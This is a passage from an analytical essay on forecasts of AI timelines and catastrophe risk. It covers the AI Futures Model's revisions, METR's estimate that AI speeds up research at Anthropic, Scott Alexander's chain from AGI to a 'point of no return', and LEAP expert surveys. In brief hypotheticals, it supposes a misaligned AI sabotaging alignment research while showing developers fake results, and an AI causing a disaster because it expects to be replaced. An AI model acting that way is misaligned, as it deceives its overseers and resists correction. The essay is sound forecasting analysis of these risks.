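Some of the dependence follows from the equations. If automation has a large effect on research, the superhuman coder arrives earlier and the progress that follows is faster too. But the forecasters also specified that simulations with fast progress in coding should tend to have fast progress in taste. The 35% partly reflects their belief that the two go together, so it can't be used as evidence for that belief.

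Kokotajlo wasn't sure that they do. If the Automated Coder arrives late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power. The first methods that work may also waste a lot of it, which would leave plenty of room for quick improvement, so part of him expected a late arrival to lead to an extremely fast takeoff. Both effects could be real, since a hard problem would lengthen every stage while a large stock of chips would shorten the later ones. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so there is no data on which effect is stronger. If Kokotajlo's suspicion is right, people might not have more time after the Automated Coder arrives, even if it doesn't arrive until the 2040s.

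### The forecasts and the adjustments to them

The forecasters combine the model's results with their own judgment. The table compares Lifland's model results from December 2025 with what he believed after considering what the model leaves out.

| | Model | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for the Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Superintelligence within one year of it | 26% | 30% |
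| Superintelligence within three years of it | 43% | 60% |
| Median gap between the two | 5 years | 2 years |

He moved the first milestone later because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes, as AI 2027's model did, and because companies might run short of training data. He thought undiscovered mistakes would probably make takeoff slower too, but that the model's omissions mattered more. The model doesn't include AI that designs chips, builds chip factories or automates the rest of the economy. It also doesn't account for companies with a lot of AI labor switching to research that needs less computing power.

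These arguments are reasonable, but the adjustments based on them are intuitive, and they cut the median gap from five years to two. Kokotajlo's median was a year and a half. He called the model the best of its kind, but trusted it less on takeoff than on the date of the first milestone. He also expected little evidence about takeoff in the following year, and thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than the parameter values.

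### Why the first milestone moved three to five years

With median parameters, AI 2027's time horizon method put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially, and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the larger difference, about five years, as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
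| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labor | 1 year |

The first row includes the two errors critics had found in the old model: a bug in how it modeled AI's early speed-up and a failure to allow for research getting harder.

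Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's, because he had already expected the superhuman coder later than the old model did.

The new date still depended heavily on one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing it could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found a smaller effect with his own parameters, where switching to a purely exponential trend delayed the milestone by five years, to 2034. METR proposed forecasting from more direct measures instead, such as how much AI speeds up people's work.

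### The revisions of 2026

The dates soon moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newer data had persuaded them that time horizons were doubling every 4 or 4.5 months, rather than the 5.5 they had assumed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Their medians for TED-AI, which matches top human experts at virtually everything, also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the expected gap between the two milestones barely changed.

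In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a different starting point. *Coding uplift* is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If this quantity doubles every *D* months, the wait for the Automated Coder is

*D* × log₂((uplift at the Automated Coder − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

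Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. These estimates imply 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

The evidence about the current uplift was poor. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4 in April, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. But with Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, lowering the uplift from 4 to 1.04 moves the date only from September 2027 to the spring of 2030. This range is much narrower than 2028 to 2049, so the new anchor is an improvement.

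The AI Futures Project also added an anchor based on AI companies' revenue and combined all three anchors, with the most weight on uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors gave almost the same date, and became slightly more confident. But he had guessed the parameters for all three himself, and all three use the same projections of computing power and the same equations for how AI speeds up research. If one of those projections or equations is wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

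Another change made very short takeoffs less likely. The earlier version let better training methods improve AI immediately, but in reality a company first has to train a new model with them. The model now includes this delay, which matters most in the fastest simulations, where retraining could take longer than the research.

Brendan Halstead adjusted the gap from the Automated Coder to TED-AI in two ways. To allow for AI automating chip production, he capped the gap in each simulation at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. At least a quarter of the gaps therefore last two years or less, and at least half last five or less. To allow for unforeseen delays, he also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum gap.

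An eight-year takeoff in a simulation therefore has a 50% chance of being shortened, and a three-month takeoff has a 25% chance of being lengthened. The caps and floors are a return to estimating a gap directly. Because they don't depend on when the Automated Coder arrives, they probably weaken the dependence that the equations produce.

The three forecasters still disagreed about the first milestone. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

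They also made their assumption about government action consistent. Some of them had been assuming that governments wouldn't slow AI down, while their documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for this. From August, they based all their dates on the assumption that AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible. As with AI 2027's dates, a risk forecast based on them has to account for the chance of a slowdown. That chance varies between simulations, because governments and companies are more likely to intervene if AI starts improving alarmingly fast. Suppose half the simulations reach a milestone by 2029, and a lasting pause prevents it in 40% of those but in only 10% of the slower ones. The chance of reaching it by 2029 is then 30%. Using the average chance of a pause, 25%, would give 37.5%.

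### Greenblatt's gaps

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gave separate dates for two similar milestones in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He expected AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and to beat all humans on the job around 2033. But he said that if he saw AI fully automating AI research, he would expect the second milestone probably within a year. He noted that the difference between his median dates was larger than his median estimate of the time between the two milestones.

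This is consistent because the median of a sum doesn't generally equal the sum of the medians. Suppose full automation is equally likely in 2028, 2031 or 2036, and the gap between it and the next milestone has a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting five. The median date for full automation is 2031 and the median gap is one year, but the median date for the next milestone is 2033, not 2032. Readers who see only the two median dates can't work out how fast a forecaster expects takeoff to be.

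Greenblatt's median expectation was that automated research would produce four or five years of progress in one year. Five years at the recent pace would be roughly the jump from GPT-3 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took about a thousand times as much computing power to train. He thought AI could do this because AI research is unusually easy to practice. Researchers can measure whether a new method trains a model faster, see when they are halfway to a goal, and usually combine improvements.

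The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that some of the most valuable ideas take much longer to test, and that the easy ones might be gone by 2030. Greenblatt replied that machine learning depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does. He thought AI lacked good intuition about the details of experiments, which is close to "research taste" in the AI Futures Model.

### A surprise in November

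On November 5, METR published an estimate of how much faster AI was improving at Anthropic. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

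The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Even so, the estimate changed several forecasts. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that the company had already crossed this threshold. She also noted that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

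Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. This put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 story, although in August they had thought events were moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

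They then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. In the new model, a surprise about the speed of research in 2026 moves every later milestone, because the simulations that match it are mostly ones where automation has large effects throughout. In AI 2027's chains, the same surprise would have left the later gaps unchanged until somebody revised them.

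But the surprise was also evidence against the model. Suppose someone had been 80% confident that the equations were roughly right, and thought a speed-up this large had a 30% chance if they were wrong. If the equations gave it a 4% chance, that person's confidence in them should fall to about 35%. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but didn't reach a strong conclusion. They also tried simpler methods, most of which put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Requiring the simulations to match both the November speed-up and a speed-up of 1.2 in May also gave later dates than matching November alone.

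All of them now expected the superhuman researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed AI down, and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They also called for a pause, which would make that assumption false. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

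### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings are not evidence about the gap between the superhuman researcher and TED-AI. People who expect a long gap usually think that AI will lack data from fields other than AI research, and faster AI research doesn't refute this. The objection applies to the weakest part of the model, the translation from research ability to general ability. The AI Futures Project had described this translation as very rough, yet the model relies on it to turn evidence about research at Anthropic into an earlier date for TED-AI. Using one set of equations for all the stages helps a forecaster learn from each observation if the stages share the same causes, but otherwise it leads the forecaster to revise estimates for stages the observation has no bearing on.

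Tadepalli also doubts that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Under a model by Greenblatt, twice as much computing power for experiments as the trend predicts would make progress 1.24 times as fast.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made them even 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their computing power. That implies AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

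If these effects multiply, accounting for a doubling of the computing power for experiments would reduce the 1.9 that METR found at Anthropic to about 1.5, which still leaves a lot for AI to explain. But the 1.4 for all developers would fall to about 1.13, close to what OpenAI's survey implies. So the result depends about as much on which models are included as on how much chips contributed.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason step by step. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. Nobody credited AI research assistants for the first jump, because they weren't good enough yet, so the second may have come from Anthropic making the same change in training later. If a single change in training caused the second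 jump, progress in 2027 should stay at the new pace or slow down, whereas AI that increasingly speeds up its own development should keep raising the pace.

### Pretraining loss and Google DeepMind

A second apparent acceleration was in OpenAI's *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for 13 models that the company tested on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

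This is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research than it seems. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use much more computing power. Some forecasters had expected a jump for such reasons. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted a substantial increase in training compute during 2026, probably mostly for pretraining, with large returns.

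Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two broader capability indexes show no matching break in OpenAI's trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use long outputs. An AI that thinks for many steps before answering can make up for weaker predictions at each step, so loss and the indexes needn't move together.

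Google DeepMind's recent progress is some evidence against a large speed-up from AI. Tadepalli notes that DeepMind's results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Yet its newest public models roughly match those of the other two companies, which were far ahead six months earlier. If help from AI already decided which company leads, DeepMind should have had trouble catching up. It may still be behind on unreleased models, though.

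## Scott Alexander's 2026 forecast: a full chain from AGI to the point of no return

The AI Futures Model forecasts dates but gives no probability of catastrophe. Scott Alexander's June post on Astral Codex Ten gives both dates and a probability, so a reader can follow his numbers from the first milestone to a total risk. He wrote it after someone misinterpreted his views on AI, because he wanted a list he could point people to. He doesn't combine the numbers into a chain himself.

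### Four gaps that start together

Alexander gives quartiles for the arrival of AGI and for four gaps that follow it. "Bostromian" refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence.

| Forecast | What it measures | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| Diffusion gap | From AGI until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | under 3 years | under 10 years | not given |
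| Superhuman gap | From AGI until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
| Bostromian superintelligence gap | From AGI until an AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in one year | under 2 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |
| Gap to the point of no return | From AGI until humans have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wants to eliminate them | under 3 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

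His diffusion estimate starts from the personal computer, which came into use in most jobs about 20 years after it would have been invaluable in them. AI has spread faster so far, and an AGI could do much of the work of installing itself. Regulation is his main reason for allowing more than three years. For the superhuman gap, he points to chess and Go, where programs went from beating some professionals to beating everyone in only a few years.

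He is less sure about Bostromian superintelligence. New technology has usually come from many people tinkering with the previous generation of technology. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, no AI could make a century of technological progress in a year, however intelligent it was. But progress is already many orders of magnitude faster than it was in 4000 BC, so large accelerations are possible.

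All four gaps are measured from AGI, so the forecast for the point of no return is the median AGI date plus the last gap alone, which gives 2044. Adding all four medians, as if the gaps were successive stages, would wrongly give 34 years and a date of 2068. The milestones in between have no fixed order, because Alexander expects that in most cases, but not all, superhuman AI will arrive before ordinary AGI has finished spreading. The chain therefore has two milestones, AGI and the point of no return, and the other three gaps are background for estimating the time between them.

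Alexander calls that estimate "just a hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others". He thinks the point of no return probably requires either superhuman AI that has spread widely or Bostromian superintelligence that has spread to some unknown degree. But multiplying lengths of time doesn't give the wait for such a combination. If two things must both happen, the wait lasts until the later one, and if either is enough, it lasts until the earlier one.

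Alexander's quartiles can be used to check his guess that AI has a 25% chance of passing the point of no return within three years of AGI and a 50% chance within ten. This check assumes that the superhuman and Bostromian gaps are always short together or long together, since both measure how fast AI gets smarter, and that diffusion is independent of them. If a Bostromian superintelligence is unstoppable even before it leaves the lab, the chances are about 32% within three years and 63% within ten. If it also has to wait until AI does half of knowledge work, they are 10% and 38%. His guess is near the middle of both ranges, so it roughly agrees with his other numbers. The ranges are wide because he doesn't know how much control over the world a superintelligence needs. An AI that was extremely good at persuasion might need very little, and he considers this the easiest way for the point of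 no return to come early.

### Twenty percent, then thirty

Alexander estimates a 50% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged. He lowers this to 20% given the effort companies actually make.

His main argument for the lower figure is that an AI able to solve the alignment problem might arrive before any AI that could take humanity past the point of no return. If it does, it can make its successors safe. He thinks the least intelligent AI that could solve alignment might be no smarter than the best human researchers, because a company could run millions of copies of it for what would amount to centuries of work.

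This could fail because alignment is partly a philosophical problem, while companies mostly train AI on tasks with clear answers. A misaligned AI might also do bad research on purpose. Alexander replies that such an AI would want its successor to share its own goals, so it would have to solve alignment properly while showing its developers fake results. He thinks they would have a fair chance of catching it. He is more optimistic than most alignment researchers and admits that this is probably because he doesn't understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

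In Alexander's most likely scenario, AIs as good as the top human alignment researchers arrive in the early 2030s and the point of no return comes around 2040. He gives the same 20% for all takeoff speeds, but a shorter gap would leave those AIs less time to work on alignment, so the figure is presumably too low for fast takeoffs and too high for slow ones.

Alexander gives a further 30% to anything else that permanently curtails human potential. A partly misaligned AI might do it, or an AI that faithfully serves a terrible regime. He also includes disasters on the way to superintelligence, such as a nuclear war or a bioweapon that kills everyone.

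The 30% applies only to the 80% of cases where the first danger doesn't materialize, so the total is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

or 44%. With the 50% figure for companies that follow ordinary incentives, it would be 65%. Both totals assume that AI does pass the point of no return. Alexander gives no probability that it never will, though his quartiles leave a 25% chance that the gap lasts 50 years or more.

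### The risk by the end of 2045

Alexander doesn't give a risk for any particular year. The calculation that follows uses his quartiles, but the calculation itself and the assumptions needed to fill in the rest are not his.

We take "by 2027" to mean by the end of 2027, and likewise for the other years. We spread the first 25% of AGI's probability evenly from the post's publication in June 2026 to the end of 2027, the next 25% over 2028 to 2034, and the third 25% over 2035 to 2045. For the gap between AGI and the point of no return, we spread 25% evenly over the first three years, 25% over the next seven and 25% over the next forty. For now, we assume that the length of the gap does not depend on when AGI arrives.

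| When AGI arrives | Probability | Average chance of passing the point of no return by the end of 2045 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to 2027 | 25% | 55% | 14% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 25% | 53% | 13% |
| 2035 to 2045 | 25% | 32% | 8% |
| After 2045 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | | 35% |

Multiplying the 35% by 0.44 gives a risk of 15.4%.

If early arrival and short gaps go together perfectly, the earliest tenth of AGI dates comes with the shortest tenth of gaps, and so on. The median AGI date of 2034 then always comes with the median gap of ten years, which puts the point of no return at the end of 2044. The probability that it falls before the end of 2045 is 50.5%. The risk is 22.2%, almost 1.5 times the earlier figure, even though Alexander's numbers are unchanged.

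The opposite assumption is that early arrival always comes with a long gap. It puts only 7% of the probability before the end of 2045 and gives a risk of 3%. This assumption is an extreme version of Kokotajlo's suspicion about late arrivals and fast takeoffs.

Alexander's reasons suggest that early arrival and short gaps mostly go together. He expects AI that improves itself to make AGI arrive sooner and to shorten the gaps after it. He lists shortages of computing power and the limits of current methods as reasons for both a late AGI and a long superhuman gap. A figure between 15% and 22% therefore fits his views better than one below 15%.

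His most likely scenario, with AGI in 2031 and the point of no return in the late 2030s or early 2040s, is another reason to prefer the higher end. If the gap between the two is independent of the AGI date, the median for the point of no return is about 2062, assuming the last 25% of AGI's probability is spread evenly over the 50 years after 2045. If the gap and the AGI date are perfectly correlated, the median is 2044, which is much closer to his scenario. The scenario doesn't contradict independence, because a most likely date can be well before the median when a forecast has a long tail, but it fits better with correlation.

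The 15% to 22% is the chance that the point of no return will have passed by 2045, though people might not be dead or oppressed until years later. Alexander counts the point as passed once AI controls so much of the government or economy that humans can no longer organize to change course, even if it couldn't yet kill everyone.

### Disasters that happen too early

Alexander's 30% includes disasters from the wrong stage. He defines it as a risk that remains if the first AIs past the point of no return don't eliminate humanity, but if a bioweapon kills everyone on the way to superintelligence, no AI will reach that point. The same problem applies to one of his reasons for worrying about nuclear war, that a country about to lose the AI race might attack the country about to win it. These disasters belong to the stage before the point of no return, or even to the years before AGI.

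This makes the dated risk too low, because the calculation above delays every catastrophe until AI passes the point of no return. Alexander doesn't say how much of the 30% comes from early disasters, but his discussion of a 30-year pause in AI development gives a rough idea. He uses what he calls "fake numbers" for the risk that humanity destroys itself during the pause: 5% from bioweapons, 5% from nuclear war and 5% from social decline. At the same yearly rates, the risk from bioweapons and nuclear war between June 2026 and the end of 2044 would be about 6%.

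Suppose early disasters account for 6 of the 44 percentage points of risk, and 5 of those 6 points fall before the end of 2045. The other 38 points still depend on passing the point of no return, and 35% of them, about 13 points, fall by the same date. The estimated risk by the end of 2045 then rises from 15% to 18%. The total over all time stays at 44%, so the mistake doesn't matter to someone who only wants the eventual risk.

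According to a footnote, the dates assume no catastrophe such as a nuclear war, and no international pause. Combining them with the 30% counts the harm from a nuclear war but ignores the delay it would cause if humanity survived. A war that destroyed most of the world's chip factories without ending civilization might delay AGI by decades.

The forecast assigns no separate risk to the stage between AGI and the point of no return, but Alexander gives a 50% chance of a "warning shot" before the point of no return. This would be an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks or the start of the COVID pandemic did. It might come from an AI that is too erratic to wait for a better moment, or from one that expects its developers to replace it soon and prefers a long shot to doing nothing. A warning shot would change the rest of the chain, because frightened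 governments are more likely to slow AI down.

### Why his stated overall risk is 20%

Alexander has long said that his overall probability of doom is 20%, less than half of the chain's 44%.

The most likely explanation is that he means something narrower by "doom". He also gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity. If doom means only this, the two figures agree. If it also includes lasting tyranny and everything else in the 30%, they agree only if AI has less than a 50% chance of ever passing the point of no return, which would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the post. Carlsmith's estimate covers any permanent loss of power by nearly all of humanity, and Alexander's 20% may leave out some of those cases, so the two aren't directly comparable.

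His arguments about tyranny don't explain why he puts the second risk as high as 30%. He has trouble imagining how a company's leaders could secretly make an AI loyal to themselves, since members of the alignment and security teams would have to go along with it. He finds a government coup scarier, but thinks life would probably be fine even under most successful dictators, who would be secure and enormously rich, with little reason to be cruel. He doesn't break the 30% down, but perhaps most of it comes from partly misaligned AI, or perhaps he was allowing for dangers he hadn't thought of.

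He also gives a 40% chance that the world in 2100 looks like utopia to the people living in it. In half of those cases it wouldn't look like utopia to us, for example because people are very happy with endless entertainment but have lost important parts of human life. Some would call that a permanent curtailment of human potential, so the same future could count toward both the 40% and the 44%, and subtracting one figure from the other could mislead.

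Alexander then considers how a pause would change his 20% estimate. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If such a pause removed the danger completely, his estimate would fall to 12%. He keeps it at 20% because he thinks a pause is most likely in worlds that were already safer, where progress is slow and warning shots are common. He also thinks a pause would mainly postpone the danger, perhaps for centuries, without making it much smaller. He writes that his "real" figures are a few points above 20% with no pause and a few points below when he accounts for the possibility of one, and he rounds both to 20%. He admits that he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

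A pause matters a great deal to the risk by 2045, though it makes little difference to the eventual risk. Alexander thinks a good pause could buy 20 to 50 years, enough to move many of the dangerous cases past 2045. If every case had a 40% chance of a pause lasting beyond 2045, the risk would fall from 15.4% to 9.2%. That reduction is probably too large, since governments have less time to negotiate when AI advances quickly. If the chance of such a pause were only 25% in the cases where AI would otherwise pass the point of no return by 2045, the risk would fall to 11.6%.

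### What readers disputed

Readers of the post debated the 25% chance of AGI by 2027 at length. One offered to bet, at the three-to-one odds that 25% implies, that employment in knowledge work wouldn't collapse by the end of that year. Others replied that this confused the arrival of AGI with its diffusion. They multiplied the 25% chance of AGI by the 25% chance of a diffusion gap under three years, and got a one in sixteen chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge work by 2030.

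The readers were right about the confusion, but their 6% is too low because it leaves out other ways to meet the same deadline, such as AGI in 2028 followed by a gap of one year. Including these, with the interpolation used above, raises the probability to 8% if the gap is independent of the AGI date, and to 25% if an earlier AGI date always means a shorter gap.

One skeptic put the chance of AGI within 18 months close to zero, arguing that technologies such as smartphones improve quickly for a while and then level off. Another reader thought that Anthropic's Claude Fable already met Alexander's definition of AGI. A third disagreed because the model still got stuck in loops and refused even simple biology tasks.

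This dispute affects the risk by 2045 less than its intensity suggests. Removing all the probability before 2028 and scaling up the rest lowers the risk from 15.4% to 12.4%. Assuming that AGI had already arrived when Alexander published the post raises it to about 25%. Even then, AI would have only a 56% chance of passing the point of no return by the end of 2045, because so many of his gaps are long. A much higher risk by that date would require shortening the gap or raising the 44%.

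### The forecast after November

Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on dates. He prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, partly because he can't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow the discovery of better algorithms. When Astral Codex Ten published his forecast on June 11, the project's latest dates were from its April update.

Those dates are now outdated. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Since TED-AI could automate all white-collar work, it would easily meet Alexander's definition of AGI. Someone who still deferred to the group would have to raise Alexander's 25% to at least 35%. Raising it to 50%, and scaling down the probabilities of later dates to match, gives a 42% chance of passing the point of no return by the end of 2045 and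 a risk of 18%.

A shorter gap between AGI and the point of no return would raise the risk more. Alexander's median forecast is that AI becomes smarter than the top human geniuses four years after AGI. If AI passed the point of no return as soon as that happened, the risk by the end of 2045 would be at least 22% with his original AGI dates. The November evidence was about the speed of AI research, so it may be a reason to shorten this gap too, but it is little help in predicting how fast AI will spread through the economy or how much of the economy it needs to control.

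Mowshowitz, reacting to the November forecasts rather than Alexander's, considered it realistic but unlikely that humanity would pass the point of no return during 2027. Alexander's quartiles imply about a 2% chance of this by the end of that year if the gap is independent of the AGI date, and about 9% if an earlier AGI always means a shorter gap. Any difference between the two forecasters may partly come from how they define the milestone. For Mowshowitz it is the point where human decisions can no longer change how things turn out, which could happen even if no AI had the goal of eliminating anyone. He also expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course. If that takes several years, two forecasters who expect the same events could date the point of no return years apart.

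## Stage risks that depend on the pace of progress

Scott Alexander's forecast on Astral Codex Ten gives the same 20% chance of a hostile AI whether takeoff is fast or slow. Many other forecasters think the speed matters a great deal. If they are right, nobody can put a number on a stage's risk without saying how long the stage lasts. The length is uncertain, so the right figure is an average:

stage risk = the sum, over every possible gap g, of P(gap of g years) × P(catastrophe | gap of g years)

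The gap here means the time AI would take to reach the next milestone if no catastrophe interrupted it.

Suppose a stage has a 30% chance of lasting one year and a 70% chance of lasting ten, and that the risk of catastrophe is 50% if it lasts one year and 10% if it lasts ten. The stage risk is then 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10%, or 22%. A forecaster who considers only the median length, ten years, will underestimate the risk at 10%.

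Using the mean gap, 7.3 years, can also give the wrong risk. If each extra year reduces the risk by the same proportion, the risk at 7.3 years is about 16%. That figure is too low because the first extra years reduce the risk most, and in some cases there are no extra years.

The short gap contributes 15 of the 22 percentage points of risk, and catastrophes in that case come earlier. If a year passes with neither a catastrophe nor the next milestone, the gap must be the long one, and the remaining risk drops to about 9%. A simulation can account for this by drawing the gap's length first and then using the risk for that length.

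### What a panel of experts expects

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly answer survey questions, including some about how the risk depends on the pace of progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

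In the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, first assuming slow progress up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The table gives the median expert's answers.

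| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), AI is an assistant that can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and cuts years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are.

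The scenarios describe how far AI has come by 2030, which isn't quite the same as how long a stage lasts. The rapid scenario is more dangerous partly because AI has already passed more milestones. But in the slow scenario, AI has another 70 years to catch up before 2100. The experts' two figures for 2100 still differ by a factor of five, though they should be fairly close if the experts thought slow progress only postponed the same danger. Either they expect AI in the slow scenario to remain far behind for most of the century, or they think the extra time makes powerful AI safer when it comes.

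Their written reasons at least partly support the second explanation. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, so most panelists think a smaller disaster of this kind is more likely than not.

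### Combining the scenarios

A reader who wants one number has to weight each scenario's risk by the scenario's probability, which statisticians call the law of total probability:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe | slow) + P(moderate) × P(catastrophe | moderate) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe | rapid)

Karger and colleagues give the weights from the panel's February 2026 wave. Among 231 experts, the median probabilities were 23.7% for slow progress, 50.2% for moderate and 20.0% for rapid. Medians needn't add up to 100%, and these add up to 93.9%. Scaling them to total 100% gives about 25%, 53% and 21%.

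The institute's summary of the ninth wave gives no risk for moderate progress, so the total risk can only be bounded. The risk by 2100 is 3.7% if moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, and 8.0% if it is as dangerous as rapid progress. The corresponding ranges are 0.3% to 0.8% by 2030 and 1.9% to 4.0% by 2050.

These ranges leave out several other uncertainties. For example, the panelists who expect rapid progress may also be the ones who find it dangerous. Combining the answers question by question ignores any such correlation, as it did with Carlsmith's reviewers, so the total could be too low.

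Some of the weights may not be probabilities either. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the original scenario question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Someone who was sure that a third of the panel would choose "rapid" should have answered 33% for it, even if they were equally sure that more would choose "moderate". The institute corrected its report. Karger and colleagues treat the February answers as probabilities, but some panelists may still have been predicting vote shares.

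The panel's forecasts of AGI also fit poorly with a 20% chance of rapid progress by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying these gives 20% by 2039, nine years after the rapid scenario's date. The two tests differ slightly. The institute's AGI has to beat nine out of ten professionals at most of the work in every desk job, but it doesn't need robots, as the rapid scenario does.

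However, both surveys came before November's evidence that AI was speeding up research. Someone who raised the chance of rapid progress to 50%, and lowered the chance of moderate progress by the same amount, would put the risk by 2100 at 6.0% to 8.0%. The upper figure doesn't change because it is calculated as if moderate progress were as dangerous as rapid progress. Knowing the risk under moderate progress would therefore help at least as much as better estimates of how likely each scenario is.

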